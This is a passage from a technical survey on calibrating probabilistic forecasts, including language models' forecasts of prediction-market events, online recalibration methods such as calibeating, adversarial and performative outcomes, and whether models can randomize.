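$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\ \le\ \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

If α_1 = 0.1, the miss rate after 10,000 rounds is within 1.8 percentage points of 10%, whatever the outcomes were. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 18 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much use. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the width of the intervals fluctuate more. The update is deterministic, so the guarantee still holds if an adversary sees each interval before choosing the outcome.

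Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of share prices. With a fixed α_t, the intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would have with independent draws. Gibbs and Candès show results for four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method worked well on all twelve.

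Intervals can have the right coverage without being useful. A forecaster could announce an interval containing every possible outcome for nine rounds, announce an empty interval in the tenth, and then repeat the cycle. This gives exactly 90% coverage after every ten rounds, whatever the outcomes, without using any data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, called the "Trivial Predictor". It is similar to always forecasting 0.5 when binary outcomes alternate, which is calibrated but uninformative.

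In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) rule out the Trivial Predictor with a second measure. If an interval extends a distance r on either side of the prediction and the outcome is at a distance R, the loss is 0.9 × (R − r) when the interval is too short and 0.1 × (r − R) when it is too long. They compare a method's total loss with that of the best fixed r. Suppose the outcome is always at a distance of 1 and the largest possible distance is 10. The best fixed r is then 1, which has no loss. The Trivial Predictor's nine intervals with r = 10 and one with r = 0 have a total loss of 9, so it falls behind by an average of 0.9 per round. Applying the adaptive update directly to r, with a suitable step size, keeps the total difference over T rounds to order √T.

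When outcomes are categories, coverage can be checked more directly, because Noarov and colleagues can guarantee it separately for prediction sets of each size. A forecaster that alternates between empty and full sets fails this check because empty sets never contain the outcome.

A strong enough opponent can still make informative intervals impossible. Suppose Nature sees each interval and picks an outcome outside it whenever one exists. The adaptive method misses 23 times in a row, α_t falls below zero, and from then on about nine in ten of its intervals cover every possible outcome. No other method could do better, because only such an interval can contain the outcome this opponent picks. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares the average length of the intervals with the length of the best fixed interval in hindsight, which would also have to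 be long in this case.

### Free-text answers

When a question has no list of possible answers, researchers usually let the model answer and then ask it for the probability that its answer is correct. This reduces many possible outcomes to two, correct or incorrect, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) explains for top-answer calibration. All the binary methods then apply, but the forecast contains less information.

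When a model states a probability only for its chosen answer, the probabilities of the other answers are missing. Suppose a model says with 60% confidence that a machine stopped because of a worn bearing. The remaining 40% might belong to a faulty sensor, which is harmless, or to a cracked shaft, in which case nobody should restart the machine. The 60% can be perfectly calibrated in both cases. This is the same problem as with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), except that here nobody can check the other probabilities, because the model never stated them.

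The forecaster also influences which event it forecasts. If it answers "a mechanical fault" instead of "a worn bearing", it is more likely to be right and can state a higher probability, but the answer is less useful. It would even be perfectly calibrated if it always gave an absurd answer with a probability of 0%. The accuracy and specificity of its answers therefore matter as much as its calibration error.

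Evaluators must also decide which answers mean the same thing. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) samples many answers to the same question from a model, groups them by meaning, and compares the confidence in a group with whether that group is correct. This recovers some information about the alternatives, but it measures how often the model gives an answer, which can differ from the probability the model would state. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a prompt for grouping ten answers. The prompt treats "Mount Everest" and "Everest" as the same answer and ignores phrases such as "I think".

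Other answers are harder to group. Suppose a model answers "1969" five times, "the late 1960s" three times and "1972" twice. A strict judge puts only the "1969" answers in the largest group, which gives a confidence of 50%. A lenient judge includes "the late 1960s" and gets 80%. The judge's standard also determines which answers count as correct, so the same ten answers can look overconfident under one standard and well calibrated under another.

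## What measured calibration of language models shows

People use "a language model's probability" to refer to several numbers, which can differ widely. Before writing each token, or piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It can also write down how likely it is that an answer it has just given is correct, or that a future event will happen. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.3-70B about 1,614 events from Polymarket and Metaculus, a forecasting site. The probabilities it wrote down differed from the actual frequencies by 12 percentage points on average, while the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differed by 27. The model reasons before it answers, and its reasoning often pushes the token probability of one answer close to 1.

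Most of the studies below use the probabilities that models write in their answers, because many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. The studies usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and average the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin.

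### Confidence in an answer

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) gave eleven small models two multiple-choice tests and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. One test has school science questions, and the other, TruthfulQA, has wrong options that repeat popular misconceptions. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their confidence, which hardly changed with size.

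The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how hard the test is. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.043 on the science questions, where it answered 88% correctly, and 0.211 on TruthfulQA, where it answered 69% correctly. Either ECE predicts the model's calibration in use only if users ask questions of similar difficulty.

### Forecasts of events

Li and colleagues tested six models on Polymarket questions without giving them search results or market prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of these questions that resolved "yes" would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, which was not reliably better than the constant, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234.

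For Claude Opus, Li and colleagues also split the score into its parts:

$$\underbrace{0.012}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{0.215}_{\text{uncertainty}}=0.193$$

A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and frequency. Closing that gap would only lower the score to 0.181. Most of the error comes from poor resolution, which means the model doesn't separate events that will happen from those that won't very well. On questions that resolved before 2025, some of which the model may have seen in training, resolution was better (0.048) but reliability was worse (0.023).

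The models' training data may also include the outcomes of some later questions. Li and colleagues assume that no Claude model was trained on outcomes from after June 2025, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four models, including January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6.

Models do better when they get current information. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ran a live benchmark called Prophet Arena, which gave 23 models the same news summaries and market prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi, another prediction market. They highlight five of the models:

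| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market, but they had seen its prices, so the table doesn't show how well they forecast on their own. About three quarters of the events were sports, so these figures may not hold for questions about politics.

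Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested the newest models in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and let each model search for information published before that date, with prediction markets blocked. Converted to Brier scores, GPT-6 Astra's results are 0.173 with search and 0.209 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5's are 0.181 and 0.202. A constant forecast at the actual share of "yes" outcomes, 62%, would have scored 0.236.

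Astra's ECE with search was 0.058 and Opus 5.5's was 0.110, although their Brier scores were close. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.06 if its forecasts were spread evenly over the ten bins, with about 29 questions in each. Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, while Opus 5.5's is probably too large to be chance. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) likewise found that four models made similar predictions for 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration.

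Comparisons of language models with the best human forecasters mostly measure accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November 2026.

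The humans made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones the latest models answered. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the question's estimated difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term or generated from data series, and that these favour AI. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable. The institute partly answered it in a later post, which reported that the leading system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These comparisons do not establish that the systems are as well calibrated as superforecasters.

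### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

A developer who has a model's past forecasts and their outcomes can fit a curve that turns each stated probability into a corrected one. Platt scaling, in the version that Dai and colleagues use, fits two numbers, A and B:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ap+B)}}$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Dai and colleagues fitted both isotonic regression and Platt scaling on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested them on the 1,614 later questions. Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129.

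Neither method adds knowledge about individual events. Shen proves that a strictly increasing correction leaves the ranking of the forecasts unchanged. In an extreme case from his tests, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of Gemma3-1B on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030. The model was right only a quarter of the time, and its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the corrected confidence gave little information beyond the model's average accuracy.

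The correction also depends on new questions resembling those used to fit it. Dai and colleagues tested this by applying the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

| Forecasts from Qwen3-32B | ECE on Polymarket and Metaculus | ECE on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| After training on resolved events | 0.046 | 0.159 |
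| After correction by a second model | 0.046 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling made the forecasts better calibrated on the first two sites and worse on Kalshi. A difference between sites in how often events happen would be enough to cause this. Suppose a model gives events an average probability of 30% on one site, where 20% of them happen. A curve fitted to that site lowers the model's forecasts. If the model averages 40% on another site, where 45% happen, its forecasts there are already too low, and the curve lowers them further.

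The last row of the table shows Dai and colleagues' own method, a small language model that reads the question as well as the forecast. It learned from outcomes and from human forecasts on the same questions. It did better on Kalshi than the fixed curves, possibly because it can correct different kinds of question differently. One new site isn't enough to show that it will work everywhere.

Shen instead uses past answers to guarantee an error rate. He uses 200 questions with known answers to search for a confidence level above which he can guarantee, with 95% probability, that the model is wrong at most 20% of the time. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a level, and none had one for a 10% error rate. The guarantee again requires later questions to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

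### Training on resolved events

Developers can also train the model itself on events whose outcomes are known. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question the model searched for evidence, stated a probability p and received a reward of 1 − (p − x)², where x is the outcome. If the event has chance q, the expected reward is

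$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2$$

which is highest when p = q, so the reward favours honest probabilities.

On 265 later questions, training reduced the model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128. Part of the reduction may come from comparing different sets of questions, since the untrained model gave a forecast for only 79% of them and the trained model for almost all. The trained model's Brier score was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 against 0.256), but with 265 questions this is practically a tie.

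A single outcome is a noisy guide to the right probability. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a die. The correct forecast for a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, that forecast receives a reward of 0.31 under the rule above, while a forecast of 100% receives the full reward of 1. To test how much this noise matters, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and trained a small model on random outcomes drawn with that chance. The model learned almost as well in one run as a model trained on the exact answers, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

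Levy trained the model on current Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. This removes most of the noise, but the model also learns the market's mistakes. He judged the forecasts by how close they came to market prices, which doesn't show whether they were calibrated against what happened.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Suppose a model says 90% for 100 events, and 90 of them happen. For half of the events, the market price is already close to 0 or 1 when the model answers, and for the other half traders are still undecided. The model doesn't see the prices. The results might look like this:

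| Questions in the test | Forecast | Events that happened | The model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90% | 90 (90%) | calibrated |
| The 50 nearly settled ones | 90% | 49 (98%) | underconfident |
| The 50 undecided ones | 90% | 41 (82%) | overconfident |

The forecasts are the same in every row. Dawid's theorem guarantees calibration only on selections that use information the forecaster had, and selecting by price uses information this model lacked. A benchmark's designers can therefore change how confident a model appears without looking at any outcome.

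Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, to exclude those that traders had effectively settled. When the models couldn't see the price, all of them scored worse on these questions than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25. This implies that their forecasts were too far from 50%, since moving each one halfway towards 50% would have lowered the average squared error. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 even though it could search the web. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a better score for the same model, 0.227, on 300 questions from Kalshi. On the 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model scored 0.095 and a calibrated external forecast scored 0.076. These low scores depend as much on the questions as on the models.

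The share of events that happen has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that GLM 5.3 without search scored 0.157 on 300 Polymarket questions, of which 22% resolved "yes", and 0.219 on their main set, where 62% did. On both sets it was only about 0.015 better than always forecasting that set's actual share of "yes" outcomes, so almost all of the difference between the two scores came from the questions.

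Selecting questions by their outcomes is worse, because it can make evidence look more reliable than it was. Wang and colleagues report that Hindcast, another 2026 benchmark, keeps only markets for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. A forecaster who read those posts and reasonably gave the side they supported an 80% chance would be right more than 80% of the time and look underconfident. A set of surprising news events would instead make forecasters look overconfident.

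### When the forecast changes the outcome

All these figures also rest on the assumption that the outcomes don't depend on the model's forecasts. That assumption certainly holds when the events happened before the model answered, as in the tests by Li, Wang, Afifi, Dai and their colleagues. It can fail once a company publishes the forecasts or acts on them.

In the earlier example, the supplier is late with probability 0.6 − 0.5p after the company publishes a forecast of p. If the supplier is late 60% of the time when it sees no forecast, a model that forecasts 60% is perfectly calibrated in tests where the supplier doesn't see the forecast. Once the company publishes that forecast, only 30% of deliveries are late.

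Recalibrating on the new record doesn't solve the problem either. Platt scaling or isotonic regression would replace 60% with about 30%, but when the published forecast is 30%, the supplier is late 45% of the time. A correction fitted once to past outcomes won't necessarily reach the fixed point at 40%. Online recalibration is designed to respond to such changes by updating the correction as outcomes arrive.

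## Giving a language model's probabilities a worst-case guarantee

A language model with fixed weights can't guarantee calibration by itself. Even if a developer puts the model's past forecasts and their outcomes into the prompt, nothing ensures that the model will adjust its forecasts by the right amount. A guarantee needs a procedure that updates the next forecast by a known rule after each outcome.

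The model can still do most of the forecasting. It reads the question and states a probability, which a second program, an online recalibrator, converts into the probability the company announces. The guarantee covers only the announced probabilities.

A single correction from 60% to 30% missed the fixed point at 40% for the supplier who reacts to published forecasts. Suppose the company places 100 orders a month and updates its forecast each month to the share of deliveries that have been late so far. It announces 60% in the first month and 30% in the second. About 75 of the 200 deliveries are late, so it announces 37.5% in the third. The announced forecasts approach 40%, although the model's own forecast stays at 60%.

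### Replacing a stated value by its record

Whenever the model states a probability, the recalibrator outputs how often the event happened in the earlier rounds in which the model stated that same probability. This is the simplest form of what Foster and Hart call calibeating, which means beating the model's Brier score by the calibration part of that score.

For example, a model gives 100 answers with a stated probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. Its Brier score is

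$$0.7\times(0.9-1)^2+0.3\times(0.9-0)^2=0.25$$

The calibration part is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and the refinement is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who knew the final frequency could have announced 0.7 every time and scored 0.21. The recalibrator has to learn that frequency as it goes, which adds some error.

Foster and Hart calculate this cost with an identity for the variance. Let x_i be the outcome of the i-th answer with this stated value, and let x̄_i be the average of the first i outcomes. Then

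$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2$$

The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the final frequency. Without the factors 1 − 1/i, the right side would be the recalibrator's total squared error. For any sequence of outcomes, the recalibrator's total therefore exceeds the other by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is less than ln n + 1.

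For 100 answers, the bound on the recalibrator's extra loss is 0.056 per answer, more than the 0.04 it could gain. The actual extra loss is usually much smaller. If the right and wrong answers come in random order and the recalibrator outputs 0.9 the first time, its expected score is about 0.223.

The recalibrator can instead output (r + ½)/(n + 1) after n answers of which r were right, so it starts at 0.5. This divides the bound by four, to 0.014 for 100 answers, so the score is at most 0.224 whatever order the right and wrong answers come in. Foster and Hart also prove that no method can achieve a substantially lower bound in the long run.

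The bound holds even if an opponent sees each of the recalibrator's probabilities before choosing the outcome. Suppose the model always gives 0.9 and the opponent contradicts the recalibrator every time, so that the event happens about half the time. The model's forecasts would score 0.41, while the recalibrator's would score about 0.25. The recalibrator can't do much better because it keeps the model's bins, and the model put every question in the same one.

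A recalibrator needs a separate record for each stated value, so its possible loss from learning the correction grows with the number of values. In the study by Li and colleagues, the calibration part of Claude Opus's score was 0.012 on about 1,500 Polymarket questions. If a recalibrator sorted those forecasts into ten bins, the improved rule could lose up to 0.010 per question while learning the correction, which would offset most of the 0.012 the correction could gain.

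### Calibrating the announced numbers

The announced probabilities can have a better Brier score than the model's and still be badly calibrated. When the model's probability never changes, the recalibrator works almost like Laplace's rule, and the usual opponent can keep its calibration error at one half per round. Even without an opponent, a running frequency such as 7/10, 7/11 or 8/12 rarely repeats, so each announced probability has few outcomes to check it against. More recalibrators could be added, each correcting the one before, but each would add its own loss while it learned.

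Foster and Hart avoid this by adding the randomized method that hedges between two neighbouring values:

1. The recalibrator fixes a grid of values that it may announce. It keeps a separate set of accounts over this grid for each value that the model may state.
2. When the model states 0.9, the recalibrator opens the accounts for 0.9. If 0.65 has a surplus there and 0.75 a shortfall, it draws one of the two at random, with probabilities that balance the old errors.
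3. When the outcome is known, the recalibrator enters it in the same accounts.

The accounts group the rounds by both the model's stated probability and the announced number. This grouping is finer than grouping by either one alone, so its refinement is no higher than that of the model's forecasts or the announced numbers. Foster and Hart prove that the expected Brier score of the announced numbers exceeds the refinement of the finer grouping by at most a small amount, so the score is at most the model's refinement plus that amount. The calibration part of the announced numbers, which is their Brier score minus their own refinement, is also at most that amount.

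With M stated values, N announced values and a grid that comes within δ of every probability, the excess is at most

$$\delta^2+\frac{MN}{T}\left(\ln\frac{T}{MN}+1\right)$$

If M and N are both 10 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.010 after 100,000 rounds. It applies to a squared error, so the expected calibration error is at most about 0.10 per round. After 3,000 rounds the bound is 0.15, which allows a calibration error of up to 0.39 per round and is too loose to be useful.

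*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why calibeating works for any proper score, not just the Brier score. A score is proper if an honest probability has the best expected result. The method runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each value the model states. Each copy only has to do almost as well as the best constant forecast for its own rounds. The refinement is exactly the combined loss of those best constants, so adding up the copies' losses gives calibeating.

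When several models are combined, Foster and Hart's simplest method keeps a record for every combination of stated values, so five models with ten values each require 100,000 records. Chen and colleagues instead recalibrate each model separately and then weight the results by their past scores. The overhead then grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues can also keep the announced probabilities calibrated while holding the total excess in the Brier score to its best possible order. With ten stated values and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, this reduces the excess from about 460 to about 140 but raises the total squared calibration error from about 460 to about 1,000. Their theorems assume an oblivious adversary, so unlike Foster and Hart's, they don't cover a supplier who reacts to last month's announcements.

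### Results on data

Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) used this method before it had its current name. In *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, they sorted a model's forecasts into buckets and ran a separate randomized calibration algorithm in each. In one simulation, the original forecaster gave 0.7 before every outcome of 1 and 0.3 before every outcome of 0. A calibration algorithm that did not use these forecasts settled at 0.5, while the recalibrator learned to predict 1 when the forecast was 0.7 and 0 when it was 0.3.

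Kuleshov and Ermon also tested their method against an opponent who chose 0 when the forecast was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, while the original forecaster supplied only noise. The recalibrator quickly became calibrated, though not accurate. Calibration against this opponent is possible only under the simultaneous protocol.

The language test used a question-answering system from 2014 and the Free917 dataset. The recalibrator went through the 641 training questions and then the 276 test questions, with feedback after each answer on whether it was right. The system's own probabilities were poorly calibrated below 0.9. Recalibration improved them and kept the squared error close to the original. In a second test, on genetic data from 3,443 people with and without type 1 diabetes, recalibration brought the forecasts close to perfect calibration, and the squared error came within 0.01 of the original.

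These results depend on using a proper score, which absolute error is not. If the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1, the calibrated constant forecast is 1/3, and its average absolute error is 0.44, compared with 0.33 for always forecasting 0. Kuleshov and Ermon prove that for any score that isn't proper, no recalibrator can always become calibrated without making the score worse.

A record for each bin adapts slowly, because old outcomes count as much as new ones. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, therefore begin by updating a Platt curve after every outcome. The curve has only two numbers to learn, and its total loss stays close to that of the best fixed curve in hindsight, even on adversarial data. They simulated 6,000 rounds in which the inputs slowly moved away from those in the first 1,000, on which they had trained the original model:

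| Rounds | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, updated | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,501–2,000 | 81% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3,501–4,000 | 43% | 62% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5,501–6,000 | 24% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.13 |

By the end, the original model was usually wrong, and the updated curve reversed the model's forecasts. In the middle period, no Platt curve fitted well, so updating helped less. Gupta and Ramdas therefore add calibeating on top of the curve, either with running frequencies in ten bins or with a randomized algorithm in each bin.

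They tested both versions on four public datasets, using a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) as the original forecaster. One task was to predict which of 12,000 bank customers would open a term deposit, with the customers sorted roughly by age so that the population changed over time. Running frequencies gave the lowest calibration error on all four datasets, whether the data were sorted or shuffled.

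Gupta and Ramdas prove a calibration guarantee only for the randomized version. With ten bins, its expected calibration error is at most 0.25 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.07 after a million. Nobody chose the outcomes in these datasets to defeat the forecasts, so randomizing had no opponent to guard against in the tests. A company without such an opponent would probably do better with running frequencies.

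A recalibrator can also use information about the question besides the model's probability. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) combines many simple prediction rules into one forecast. Its algorithm, the Defensive Booster, applies defensive forecasting to a weighted mix of two tests. One test looks for a rule that correlates with the forecast's errors, and the other checks whether the errors correlate with the forecast itself. On every sequence, even one chosen by an adaptive adversary, the forecast's Brier score stays close to that of the best combination of the rules whose weights are within a size limit.

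Noarov and Roth ran the algorithm on four datasets in their recorded order. The table compares its Brier scores with those of one simple learner and of the best competing method:

| Task | Simple learner | Defensive Booster | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers opening a deposit | 0.0845 | 0.0800 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity price movements | 0.1957 | 0.0772 | 0.1006 |
| Flight delays | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
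| Whether an office is occupied | 0.0396 | 0.0071 | 0.0101 |

The best competitor combined four methods with 100 learners each, while the Defensive Booster needs only one learner. But its guarantee is weaker than calibration. For example, it could state 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally often for events that happen 40%, 30% and 80% of the time. The actual frequencies differ from the forecasts by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. These errors average zero and don't correlate with the forecasts, so a test with only a constant rule would detect no error, although every stated value is off by at least ten percentage points.

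A developer could give the Defensive Booster a language model's stated probability as an input, and the booster's guarantee would still hold. The other methods' guarantees don't depend on where the forecasts come from either. It is less clear how much the methods would improve a current language model's probabilities, because their tests used random forests, small online learners and a 2014 question-answering system.

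### Who should draw the number

Ordinary calibration against an opponent requires a random draw, which a language model might be able to supply because it already samples its words. Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models can randomize when they should, using three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

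In Foster's first task, the models played a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match the other player, Column, who wants to avoid a match. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on Top. In equilibrium, Row should still choose Top half the time, because Row has to mix Top and Bottom so that Column can't gain by favouring either action, and Column's prizes stay the same.

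All six models chose Top more often as the prize rose. At the highest prize, when they reasoned before answering, they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Similarly, people chose Top 96% of the time in the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game.

When Row's two actions had equal prizes, the models almost always chose whichever action was listed first rather than randomizing. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts and Bottom first in the rest, so the models' choices came close to 50% Top overall. Gemma chose the first action in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. Each of the commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. An opponent who knew the order of the list could have predicted nearly every choice.

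A model that drew forecasts this way would lose the protection of randomizing. If the recalibrator assigned equal chances to 0.495 and 0.505, but the model always chose 0.495, the opponent could contradict it every time. A weaker bias would also help the opponent. Without reasoning, Gemma chose the first action in 78% of replies. With a similar bias, the opponent could pick the outcome that increases the existing calibration error at the more likely forecast, and would succeed 78% of the time instead of half.

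Foster's second task is closer to what a recalibrator needs. He told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, and tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. None of the models did this reliably, and showing them their own earlier choices didn't solve the problem. He cites earlier studies in which models that had to sample from a stated distribution gave its most likely value instead. If the recalibrator required 0.75 three quarters of the time and 0.65 otherwise, such a model would always announce 0.75.

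The models followed the stated probabilities much more closely when they had access to a random number generator, but most were still exploitable in matching pennies, where they had to choose the probabilities themselves. A recalibrator calculates the probabilities from its accounts, so it needs help only with the random draw. In a 2025 study by Yang, which Foster also cites, the system supplies random choices to models in strategic games.

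The draw should therefore happen outside the model. The recalibrator is already a program, so it can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and announce 0.65 if the number is below 0.25. In Foster's experiment, the models decided whether to request a random number and were free to ignore it, whereas a program always follows the draw. A prompt could instead have the model write a long, random-looking string and calculate its choice from the characters. This makes sense only when no random number generator is available, because the result would still depend on how predictable the model's strings are. The opponent must also be unable to predict the generator's output, for example by learning its starting value.

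The company doesn't need to randomize if it only wants the better Brier score or smooth calibration. Foster and Hart's deterministic version of calibeating provides both.

### Many questions and prompt outcomes

The guarantee applies only to averages, so any single forecast can still be poor. If a model outputs 35% for the first time, on whether two countries will sign a treaty, the recalibrator has no record for that value and must output an arbitrary number. Later corrections may improve the average but can't help anyone who relied on that first forecast.

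A useful guarantee also requires many questions. For 3,000 questions, the T^(2/3) scale for randomized calibration is about 208, or 0.07 per question, ignoring constants. A recalibrator that tracks each of ten stated values separately has about 300 questions for each, and the ten errors add up to about 448, or 0.15 per question. On ordinary questions, with search but no recalibration, the measured calibration error was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. With 3,000 questions, the guarantee is therefore useful mainly when somebody may be working against the forecasts. With a million questions, the error from tracking ten values separately falls to about 0.02 per question.

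These figures assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast. If each question's outcome arrives just before the 30th question after it, the company can run 30 recalibrators in rotation, so that each receives the result of its last forecast before making another. With 3,000 questions, each recalibrator handles 100. Even with a single set of accounts in each, the total error rises to about 646, or 0.22 per question.

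Long delays also make it harder to keep the draw secret. If a supplier has three months to decide whether to deliver on time, the company has to hide the drawn number for that long. If the company orders backup stock in the meantime, the supplier may be able to infer the number from the order.

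## Testing a language model when outcomes are chosen against it

Anyone who tests a language model against an opponent has to decide beforehand what the opponent can see and what it can change. For example, if a supplier can infer the forecast from its customer's orders, a test that assumes the forecast is secret applies the wrong standard.

### What the opponent controls

When the opponent chooses the outcome without seeing the forecast, a test can require ordinary calibration from a Forecaster that randomizes. The test should average the ordinary calibration error over several runs, because the guarantees concern an expected value. It should also fix the list of permitted forecasts in advance, as Dai and Fishelson do. Otherwise, a developer could later group the forecasts in whichever way makes the error smallest.

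An opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome can force an ordinary calibration error of at least one half per round on any forecaster, so demanding ordinary calibration makes no sense. Smooth calibration is still achievable, and either the smooth calibration error or the calibration distance can be used to measure it.

An opponent who can write part of the prompt influences the forecast rather than the outcome. Irrelevant wording should not change the forecast, so a tester can vary that wording and measure how far the forecast moves.

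Outcomes may also respond to a forecast when nobody is trying to make it wrong. If a shop announces that a product will probably sell out, customers may hurry to buy it. In such cases, we can require a forecast to be correct after people have reacted to it, which the ordinary calibration error measures directly. If a company announces a 40% chance of late delivery for each of 100 orders and 41 arrive late, the forecast was about right despite the supplier's reaction.

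### When a published forecast can come true

Let f(p) be the chance of the event after the Forecaster publishes a forecast of p. For the supplier who works harder when the forecast is high, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, which happens only at p = 40% for this supplier.

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani asked in 1954 whether a public prediction can come true even though it changes events. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, they and Herbert Simon found that it can whenever f is continuous. Simon's argument uses a graph of f(p) against p, where the two are equal on the diagonal. At p = 0 the curve can't lie below the diagonal, since no chance is negative, and at p = 1 it can't lie above it, since no chance exceeds 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for more than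 two outcomes.

The adversary that Oakes and Dawid used against deterministic forecasters corresponds to

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

This curve jumps over the diagonal at 0.5, so no forecast is self-consistent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) does not assume that f is smooth and concludes that predictors can still shape social outcomes and predict them rigorously. For the adversary's function, this can only mean that the forecasts are right on average over many rounds.

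*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple formulas for milder reactions. In the first, the chance drifts towards the forecast, as it might with inflation. If the event would have had chance r without a forecast, its chance becomes αp + (1 − α)r, and for any α below 1 the only self-consistent forecast is r itself. The second formula describes an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home:

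$$f(p)=\psi(p)\cdot 0.5+\bigl(1-\psi(p)\bigr)\,r,\qquad \psi(p)=4(p-0.5)^2$$

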